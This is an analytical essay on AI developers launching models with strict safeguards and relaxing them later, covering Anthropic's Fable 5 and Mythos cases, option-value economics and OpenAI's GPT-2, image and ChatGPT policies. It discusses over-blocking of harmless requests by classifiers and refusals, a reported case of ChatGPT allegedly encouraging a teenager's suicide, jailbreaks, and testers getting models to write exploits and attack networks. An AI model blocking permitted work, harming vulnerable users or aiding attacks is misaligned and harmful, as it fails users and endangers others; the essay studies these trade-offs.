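# Launching AI models with strict safeguards and relaxing them later

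## The strategy, the case for it and its possible costs

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. Two months later it loosened the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions were blocked in the company's own tests after the change.

A developer uses this strategy when it finds that a new model has a dangerous capability, or cannot rule one out. A dangerous capability is one that could help someone cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or designing a pathogen. The developer releases the model with safeguards that it knows will block many harmless requests, and plans to loosen them as evidence comes in. On launch day, Anthropic said that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it could do so safely, that it had accepted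 "overly broad safeguards" to make this possible, and that it hoped to narrow them soon.

The developer can instead withhold the model until it trusts the safeguards. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, which it gave only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

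Or the developer can launch with light safeguards and tighten them once harm appears. Some economists defend this approach, for reasons covered below.

A developer can also give different users different access. Under a trusted access programme, vetted people or organisations get a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of medical researchers who may discuss the traits of pathogens more freely for vaccine work. Developers can combine these approaches. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards and, on the same day, gave its vetted partners the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

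### What the safeguards do

A safeguard is any measure that limits what users can get from a model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, checking who holds an account, and monitoring traffic for patterns of misuse. For the cases that follow, the most important safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. To build one, Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, produces training examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on them. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. With this arrangement, called a fallback, a false alarm does much less harm than it would if the request were refused outright.

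A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Without improving the classifier, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The Frontier Model Forum treats this trade-off as inherent in detection systems. Better classifiers ease the trade-off, but they take time to build.

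Much of biology and computer security is also dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or work serves legitimate and harmful ends. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A classifier given only the text of a question often cannot distinguish a legitimate purpose from a harmful one, and a capable attacker will phrase the question like a researcher.

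Developers respond with a safety margin, a set of probably harmless requests that they block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the idea with a picture of requests lined up from harmless to harmful. In words, and with examples from software security, it looks like this:

| | Clearly harmless | Probably harmless | Dual use | Clearly harmful |
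|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Laying out a web page | Routine debugging that touches on security | Finding vulnerabilities | Building a chain of exploits |
| No safety margin | Answer | Answer | Block | Block |
| Wide safety margin | Answer | Block | Block | Block |

Starting strict means drawing the line far to the left, and relaxing usually means moving it right. The margin created by a strict start also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak that shifts the line only slightly gives the attacker access to the second column, which contains little that is useful to them.

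Developers' false-positive figures can leave out harmless requests that their safeguards block. Anthropic counts a false positive only when its classifier flags content outside the forbidden area. If the classifier blocks a virologist's innocent question about viruses, the block is not counted, because the question falls inside that area. A company can therefore report a steep fall in false positives while the professionals who would gain most from the model see no change.

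### Three kinds of relaxation

"Loosening" can mean three things. A developer can make a safeguard more precise while still forbidding the same content, change what the safeguard forbids, or keep the rule but exempt verified users from it.

Fable 5's biology update of August 2026 was of the first kind. Anthropic retrained the classifier to allow questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. The next release, Fable 5.1, combined all three kinds. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now have the model look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. In biology, the company set up an access programme for scientists. The most capable version, Claude Mythos 5.1, remained available only to vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases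 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The distinction matters because each act needs different evidence. To introduce a more precise classifier, a developer has to show that the new version still catches what the old one caught, which it can do on a test set in a few weeks. To permit content it used to forbid, the developer has to judge that the content is less dangerous than it had feared, or that the content's benefits outweigh the danger. An exemption requires evidence about the people being exempted, and the developer's view of the capability need not change. The 60% figure combines the first two kinds of change, so it doesn't show how much the classifier improved.

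### The argument, premise by premise

One argument for launching with strict safeguards is that harm from a dangerous capability may be irreversible, while a developer can correct over-blocking by changing a setting. If a model helps someone build a pathogen, a later update cannot undo the harm, but a student whose question about enzymes was blocked can ask again once the developer relaxes the classifier.

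Economists worked out the logic of this premise for land use half a century ago. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices, such as whether to clear a forest; Henry's example was a ring road around Paris. A planner who spares the forest can still build next year, but one who clears it cannot get it back. If the planner will have better information about the forest's worth by next year, sparing it now has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, or option value for short. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take the irreversible step too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

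OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for such a forest when the planner spares it for now. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it is worth 320 in total and clearing it 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. At even odds (chosen here for simplicity), a planner who has vowed to keep the forest can expect 190, while one who waits and then takes the better course can expect 230. The freedom to choose later is therefore worth 40. A developer who launches strict and never relaxes is like the planner who made the vow, because it accepts the drawbacks of a strict launch but never uses the option to relax later.

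Option value does not always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that option value is never negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be. In their two-period model, waiting is better only if the gain forgone in the first period is smaller than the expected loss from having acted when acting proves a mistake. Arrow and Fisher had said in 1974 that an irreversible step may still be the right one. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing when there is nothing further to learn.

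A more damaging objection is that delay causes irreversible losses too. The OECD chapter raises it for climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending on emissions cuts but allows irreversible warming. With AI models, delay harms patients whose treatment comes later than it could have, and software defenders who miss a flaw that an attacker then finds. These losses may be large. Anthropic says its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. If that figure holds for other laboratories, a month without the model loses them about nine months of ordinary progress on those steps, though not on the clinical trials that follow.

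The objection seems right. Some losses from over-blocking are permanent, so the premise has to rest on the relative size of the harms rather than a difference in kind. An asymmetry remains, because losses from blocking build up month by month and stop growing when the block is lifted, while the feared harm could come all at once and be very large. The fallback to the previous model further strengthens the case for strictness, since a blocked biologist loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one.

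The second premise is that people learn something from a model's release. Economists disagree about where knowledge of harm comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks of misuse over time, and find that the best path of adoption is gradual, slow at first and then faster. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may discover harms only through real use, in which case delaying adoption delays both the benefits and the discovery of harms.

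Gans has a simple model of this. Adoption brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner starts with a probability μ that the technology is harmful and gives the second period a weight δ. Full adoption in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If the planner can then reverse adoption, full adoption is worthwhile whenever b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive. For example, take b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9. A planner who ignored the value of learning would adopt only if μ were below 10%. A planner who counted it would adopt fully up to about 17%, accepting an expected first-period loss above 10% to learn whether the technology is harmful. If adoption cannot be reversed, full adoption is best only up to about 5.5%, and for a range above that, partial adoption in the first period is best.

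This is the theory behind launching open and tightening later, and it is persuasive for many harms. Gans mainly considers lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, most of which appear in visible increments. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also reverse a release quickly. Under a US export-control order in June 2026, Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 three days after launch. But withdrawing a model does not necessarily undo the harm it has caused. If the first clear signal of danger is an outbreak, the planner learns of the danger only after serious harm has occurred. The model's d would have to include that harm, and with d that large, even a small μ rules out full adoption.

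Fisher and Hanemann treat the disagreement as an empirical question. An oil company has a reason to drill a little, because drilling is how it learns whether a field holds oil, but a government can send botanists to find out whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without cutting down the trees. Even when acting is the only way to learn, they add, it matters how much action is needed, since a few exploratory wells may be enough. Similarly, a developer that launches with strict safeguards releases the model to millions of people for most purposes, withholds the dangerous uses, and hopes to learn what it needs to know from the use it allows.

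The third premise is that the developer will lift the restriction if the evidence allows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives the most complete theory of a restriction that moves with evidence. In its model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and nobody can scale it back down. The regulator caps how far the technology may spread in each period and adjusts the cap as information comes in. Such a cap gives the best worst-case result whatever the firm privately knows. It is also the only robust rule that needs no binding promise, because the regulator would never do better by switching to another rule later. The paper also mentions that slow scaling gives people time to develop countermeasures, which for an AI developer would include better classifiers.

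That result is encouraging for the strategy, but it depends on a regulator who cares only about society's gains and losses. Company officers and government officials also care about avoiding blame. Restrictions can be easier to impose than to lift, and so outlast the reasons for them. This tendency is called a ratchet, and if it is strong, the third premise fails.

### A worked example

How much depends on the third premise can be put in numbers. The ones below are illustrative and describe no actual model.

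Let p be the chance that the capability is dangerous, and H the harm done before an open launch is tightened. Let c be the cost of strictness per month, T the number of months until the evidence is in, and N the whole horizon in months. Let r be the chance that the developer lifts the restriction if it proves needless. Starting strict is better than starting open when

cT + (1 − p)(1 − r)c(N − T) < pH

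The right side is the expected harm of an open launch. The first term on the left is the loss from strict safeguards while evidence is gathered. The second is the loss from keeping a needless restriction for the remaining N − T months. This loss arises only if the capability was harmless, which has probability 1 − p, and nobody lifted the restriction, which has probability 1 − r. If the capability proves dangerous, both approaches lead to the same restriction, so the later months don't affect the comparison.

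Suppose p = 0.05, H = 500, c = 1, T = 3 and N = 36. An open launch of a dangerous model then does as much harm as 500 months of over-blocking, and the expected harm of launching openly is 25. The expected harm of a strict launch is 3 if the developer is certain to lift a needless restriction (r = 1) and 34.35 if the developer never lifts it (r = 0). The two launches have equal expected harm near r = 0.30, and the strict launch is better above that value.

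If the safeguards are certain to be lifted (r = 1), the inequality reduces to cT < pH, the rule that Fisher and Hanemann derived for land. The rest of the left side is the developer's loss from being unable to lift them later, and it raises the value of p needed to justify starting strict. That threshold is 0.6% if lifting is certain and about 6.8% if it never happens.

The horizon, N, is more questionable than the other numbers. If it were 12 months instead of 36, strictness would do better even at r = 0, with a loss of 11.55 compared with 25. But N should measure how long the rule lasts, which can be much longer than the few months before developers replace a model, because safeguards pass from one model to the next. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, extended ones that Anthropic already ran.

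A restriction can also be relaxed partially, since a more precise classifier lowers c without ending the restriction. If c fell by 85% after the third month and the restriction then stayed permanently, the total would be about 7.7, and starting strict would still be clearly better. Anthropic's 85% fall in biology fallbacks does not imply an 85% fall in c, however, because the questions that still went to the weaker model included those of professional researchers, who probably lose the most per blocked question.

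The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison with withholding the model. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. On the crude assumption that every session is worth the same, withholding the model loses at least twenty times as much value per month as releasing it with strict safeguards. Over three months, withholding loses 60 and strict release loses 3. If the strict safeguards let through a tenth of the harm and p is still 0.05, H would have to exceed about 11,400 for withholding to be better. Some people would put H at least that high for a capability that could start a pandemic. With H above that threshold, the same reasoning favors not releasing the model at all, unless the developer can show that the safeguards let through only a tiny share of the harm.

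### Four costs and where they enter

The inequality leaves out several ways in which strictness can do lasting damage. Four of them recur in the cases.

Lost trust raises c, because people whose harmless questions were blocked may come to doubt the developer on other subjects. Lasting workarounds reduce the part of H that strictness prevents, because tricks that frustrated users find and share will also work for malicious users. Part of c continues after a restriction is lifted, because users who left for competitors do not necessarily come back. If restrictions prove politically hard to lift, r is lower.

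The table changes one term at a time, keeps the other numbers from the example, and gives the value of r above which strictness is still the better choice.

| Cost | Term | Illustrative change | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.30 |
| Lost trust | c | Rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Lasting workarounds | H | Strictness prevents only four fifths of it | 0.46 |
| Users lost to competitors | c after lifting | A fifth of it continues | 0.37 |
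| Politically hard to lift | r | r itself falls | 0.30 |

The drawbacks can also make each other worse. If a blocked user moves to a rival model with the same capability and weaker safeguards, the developer loses a customer, and if that user is malicious, the strict launch hasn't prevented any harm. How often blocked users switch and how large r is are both empirical questions.

### What a strict launch can and cannot reveal

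T and r both depend on evidence, which a strict launch produces unevenly. The developer learns of false positives almost at once, because affected users complain. Fable 5's rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The developer can also read a sample of blocked requests and see how many were harmless.

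Developers learn very little from a strict launch about the harm an open launch would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this difficulty with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, a developer that blocks a request never sees what the user would have done with the answer. The developer would expect three months without incidents whether the capability is harmless or is dangerous but effectively blocked.

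Under Gans's updating rule, a period without observed harm is weak evidence that a model is safe if strict safeguards would have kept most harm from appearing. If the initial estimate is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 90% chance of showing harm during the period, seeing none lowers the estimate to about 0.5%. If a strict launch reduces the chance of harm showing to 2%, seeing none lowers the estimate only to 4.9%.

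Evidence that could lower p must come from elsewhere. Testers can run the model without its safeguards and measure its uplift, which is the help it gives a malicious actor beyond what other available tools offer. Anthropic made a comparison of this type in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could do it. This was good evidence that the behaviour added no danger. The company still trained a stricter classifier to block it, which caused more false positives in routine coding.

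Vetted users are another source of evidence because they can report what the unguarded capability does, though vetting selects the people least likely to misuse it. Jailbreak attempts show how well the safeguard holds, but not how much harm removing it would allow. Daily complaints are evidence about c but don't change the estimate of p, so a developer that means to relax its safeguards on schedule has to plan and fund uplift tests from the start.

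## Three OpenAI restrictions: GPT-2, edited faces and sensitive conversations

OpenAI has been restricting new products and later relaxing the restrictions since 2019, three years before it launched ChatGPT. The cases below concern generated text, images of people, and conversations about distress and sex. None involves a capability as dangerous as designing a pathogen, but they are old enough to show what led the company to relax a rule and what happened afterwards.

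### GPT-2: four models in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. It was weak by today's standards. Users often needed several tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. But it wrote coherent paragraphs on a wider range of subjects than earlier models could, and OpenAI expected people to misuse it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam as possible misuses. The company published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code.

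The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Larger versions wrote more coherently, and OpenAI released them from smallest to largest.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Mean credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

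*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning behind this staged release. At each stage, OpenAI could study how people used a smaller model before deciding whether to release a larger one. The delay also gave researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become warier of what they read. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied GPT-2, including versions not yet public, under a contract that limited them to approved research. They had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. This was an early form of trusted access, which OpenAI now also uses for cybersecurity.

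The credibility scores come from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. OpenAI gave three of the models the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and each model wrote 300 stories from it. The researchers recruited 200 people online for each model. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these three ratings into a credibility score.

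The largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the next largest, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the small gain made it more inclined to publish. This was reasonable up to a point, because anyone could already get almost equally convincing text from the model released in August. But the August release had been a larger increase, of 0.65 points over the previous model, and OpenAI made it before it had these results. A developer that compares each model only with the last one it published can accept a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

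OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out some of the samples. In the post announcing the release, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

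The company also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and by talking to security experts and officials. It found people discussing misuse, but no code and no sign that they had the skill to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and say it had declined by mid-May. They add that this kind of monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

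This was better evidence than a strict launch usually produces, because the smaller models were available without safeguards to anyone who wanted to misuse them. But it covered only the less capable versions, so OpenAI had to extrapolate to the largest one.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced propaganda largely consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had said in August a usable detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

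Those two accuracy figures lead to very different shares of false alarms. Suppose a platform screens a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 1%, and the detector errs equally often on human and machine text. At 95% accuracy, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten flags would be false. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector wasn't good enough to use alone, but still released the model.

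### Replication, and why published weights are final

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 in some form. That month, two master's students at Brown University published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no earlier experience with language models, adapted code from a similar project, and used about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google provided. The students argued that if they could do this, many others could too, and that researchers needed such models to build detectors.

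Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, also trained a model of this size and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to the company and other researchers, he decided not to. His tests had shown that the copy was worse than the original, but he wrote in *Addendum* that even a poor text generator might help someone build a better one. Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can delay a release, but so many groups could reproduce the capability that persuasion could not stop it from spreading.

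The delay mattered to OpenAI because publishing a model's weights, the file containing its learned parameters, is irreversible. Anyone who has the file can copy it, run the model on their own computers and train it further, as the Middlebury researchers did. The developer cannot see this use, apply a classifier to it or cut off anyone's access. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the weights had never left its control, but deleting the GPT-2 download page would not have removed the copies people already had.

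A developer can also lose control of a model unintentionally. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a service run on the company's servers, and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

The value of withholding GPT-2 fell each time someone else replicated it. Each relaxation was irreversible, which seems a strong reason to wait. However, Arrow and Fisher's planner is the only one who can clear the forest, whereas other people could release a model comparable to OpenAI's. Once they had, withholding the original prevented little, because GPT-2 no longer gave a propagandist much extra help.

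### The charge of hype

Many machine-learning researchers thought the restriction on GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it fearmongering. The Next Web reported that Matt Gardner, another researcher, complained that journalists had received early access under an embargo while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that part of the purpose was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it.

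Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made a more careful criticism that February. He accepted that OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried and that machine-written text posed some risks. But he argued that withholding the model made sense only if OpenAI was well ahead of other laboratories, and he thought any of tens of them could produce similar work within a month or two. It took longer than he predicted, since the Brown model came out six months later, but he was right that OpenAI's lead was short.

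OpenAI had already conceded in its announcement that others could reproduce the work, and had called its decision an experiment that might be wrong. It wanted to limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first, and to give the field time to discuss publication rules. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed that, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, though some of them did not consider GPT-2 especially risky.

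The critics had a stronger case about evidence. Delip Rao, a researcher quoted by Gizmodo, said that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. Clark later agreed with much of this. In a retrospective in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that all the misuses on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than the company feared. OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news but none on impersonation, so outsiders had little reason to trust its warning about impersonation.

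Clark also suspects that the restriction backfired. He thinks fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because many wanted to prove the company wrong. He is guessing at people's motives, but the Brown students did title their post with a message that readers could replicate GPT-2 too, which fits his guess. To train their model, the students had rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset, and their version stayed in use after the restriction ended. By 2023 people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). This workaround mostly benefited research, but the same reaction to a restriction on a more dangerous capability would have done serious harm.

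The release dates depended more on a schedule than on any finding. In February OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it released the third model in August. In November it said it was keeping to its original plan, even though others had by then released larger models, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The company said in August that bad news could stop the process, but it had not said in advance how bad the news would have to be. It went ahead even though the model's text was persuasive, the model had been successfully trained on propaganda, and a detector fell short of the company's own standard.

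Competition also mattered. OpenAI cited the likelihood of replication as a reason to release the second model in May. Rivals can pressure a developer to relax its restrictions, but their models also provide evidence about uplift, and for GPT-2 that was probably the best evidence available. Publishing the larger models changed what OpenAI withheld, while the research contracts exempted verified users. No safeguard became more precise, because the published weights came with none.

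### Faces in generated images

OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The model generated images from written descriptions and could edit images that users uploaded. OpenAI kept its weights private, so it could tighten or loosen the rules at any time. The company was worried about deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. It gave a small group access and asked them not to share any realistic image of a face, including faces of people who did not exist.

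In May OpenAI reported early figures showing that users had made about three million images and that it had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those they downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, or at most 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. The rate is low, but the users were selected, knew that OpenAI was watching and had agreed not to share the riskiest kind of image.

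At the end of June OpenAI allowed users to share realistic faces, but it added two technical blocks. The system rejected uploads that contained realistic faces and refused attempts to depict public figures. OpenAI thus replaced a broad rule that depended on users' cooperation with narrower ones that its software enforced, and it became harder for users to edit photographs of themselves.

OpenAI lifted the block on uploaded faces in September 2022. It told users by email that people missed trying out hairstyles and editing family photographs, and that a reconstructive surgeon had used the tool to show patients possible results. It said improved systems for detecting and responding to misuse had made the change safe. Users still needed the consent of anyone whose picture they uploaded.

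The email gave no error rates for the improved systems, so outsiders could not check whether the improvements justified the change. The timing suggests that competition also influenced the decision. In August Stability AI had officially published Stable Diffusion's weights, which let anyone with a good graphics card edit faces at home without filters. OpenAI did not mention this. Better filters, users' requests and a new rival all gave OpenAI reason to make the change, but the public record does not show which of them determined its timing.

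OpenAI made the larger change in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Earlier versions had refused requests to depict public figures by name. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in an essay that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

Jang gave several reasons. Employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create. They also imagine how a new capability could go wrong more easily than they imagine the everyday uses that a ban prevents, so their first rules tend to be too strict. Some refusals were also insulting, since refusing to make a person in a picture look heavier implies that being heavy is offensive.

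The new rules followed from this. Adult public figures could opt out of being depicted, so OpenAI no longer had to decide who was famous enough to protect. Users could generate hate symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral settings, but not to praise extremists. Protections for children remained stricter. OpenAI mostly changed what it forbade, but the new rules also relied on more precise safeguards, because the system had to distinguish a swastika in a history lesson from one used to praise extremists.

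Jang's argument about imagination is good and applies to any developer that writes rules before launch, but the essay gave no measurements of how much harm the old refusals had prevented or how much useful work they had blocked. Competitors were also already more permissive. The image tool in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had drawn politicians and celebrities with few limits since August 2024. The immediate result for OpenAI was commercial success. Users posted large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour.

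Later events provide evidence for both choices. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped users of Sora, its video generator, from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after they had made disrespectful videos and his estate had objected. The company was able to tighten this rule quickly. Then, around the start of 2026, Grok's users turned ordinary photographs of real women and children into so many sexualised pictures that regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI restricted the feature, but the people in the pictures could not get the copies back. The fear behind the 2022 restriction was therefore justified, though how well such a tool's filters block sexual images probably matters more than whether it accepts faces at all.

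### ChatGPT and mental health

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. The company had already said that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Over the following weeks it introduced parental controls and began sending sensitive conversations to a slower model that reasons before it answers. This resembles a fallback, but OpenAI chose the second model for its care, and it was not less capable. Some adults complained that ChatGPT had become cold and started treating them as fragile.

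On 14 October Altman announced on the social network X that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions safely because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. The company planned to release a version with a warmer personality within weeks and to allow erotica for verified adults in December.

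OpenAI published its evidence afterwards, on 27 October. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the answers. In its test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

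That is an improvement, though OpenAI designed the test and defined the intended behaviour. The test measures the quality of answers, not whether users in distress fared better. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the number of users at risk would not show how many of them get poor answers, because OpenAI had picked conversations on which its models were likely to fail.

Steven Adler, who formerly led product safety at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* the next day that the public should not have to take the company's word that it had solved these problems. He wanted OpenAI to publish regular figures showing whether things were improving. The October report did not resolve his objection, because a single set of figures cannot show a trend.

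OpenAI delivered the warmer personality in November with its next model, GPT-5.1. The new approach was a more precise safeguard to the extent that its tools could recognise distress without restricting other users. The date reflected pressure from the lawsuit and the press to be strict, and from paying users who missed the friendlier GPT-4o to relax the restrictions. OpenAI had relevant evidence when Altman wrote, but nobody outside the company could examine it.

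### The promise of adult content

Altman's post had joined two restrictions, but the ban on erotica was older than the concern about suicide. Adler traced the ban to 2021, when his team found that people were using a customer's text adventure game for sexual role play, some of it violent or involving children. Better answers to people in crisis are therefore weak evidence that erotica is safe. The relevant questions are whether OpenAI can keep minors out and block the illegal material, and whether some adults will become dependent on a chatbot that flirts with them.

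The proposal was to exempt users verified as adults. It depended on age prediction, a system that estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18. In December 2025, when the feature was due, OpenAI was still testing the system in a few countries. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. The company first wanted to get better at identifying teenagers without misclassifying adults.

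OpenAI began to roll out age prediction worldwide in January, but in March it postponed adult mode again (Ekpotu, 2026, *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*). According to Android Authority (2026), a spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. The spokesperson added that the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* described the postponement as reportedly indefinite.

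Press reports gave other reasons. Weatherbed reported in *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic* that internal concerns about moderation and child protection had held the feature back. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had opposed the plan, and that the age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Both explanations may be true, since a company finds it easier to give up a feature for other priorities when its advisers dislike it.

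Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened the rules for younger users. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies to everyone it detects as under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and does not suggest that it has feelings. If OpenAI can reliably tell teenagers from adults, strict rules for teenagers make it easier to relax the rules for adults.

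So far, both the separation and the rules for teenagers look unreliable. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, found in October 2026 that the promised protections in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as described. The most recent report on adult mode, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September by the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, says that the project has no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricts erotic content for everyone.

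Altman set the original date before OpenAI had a working way to verify age, and the missing evidence then helped to delay it. OpenAI was probably right to hold back if the error rate was anywhere near 12%. But it has never said what error rate would be low enough, so users and critics can't tell how close it is to lifting the restriction.

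## Cybersecurity limits on Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, from the public. It named a condition for releasing a model like it but no date, whereas OpenAI had announced a launch month for adult content before it had a reliable way to check ages. Over the next seven months Anthropic launched a restricted version, withdrew it under a government order, tightened its safeguards and then loosened them twice.

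### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model in February. In tests it found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it also wrote a working exploit, the code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes results from outside testers, who had the model attack simulated networks. It was the first frontier model to complete an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed against a network that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way to escape a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off test computer).

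The testers concluded that the model could carry out complete attacks, without human help, on at least small organisations with weak defences. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for dangerous models, did not require this. Because Anthropic made the decision outside the policy, the policy gave no rule for when to end the restriction.

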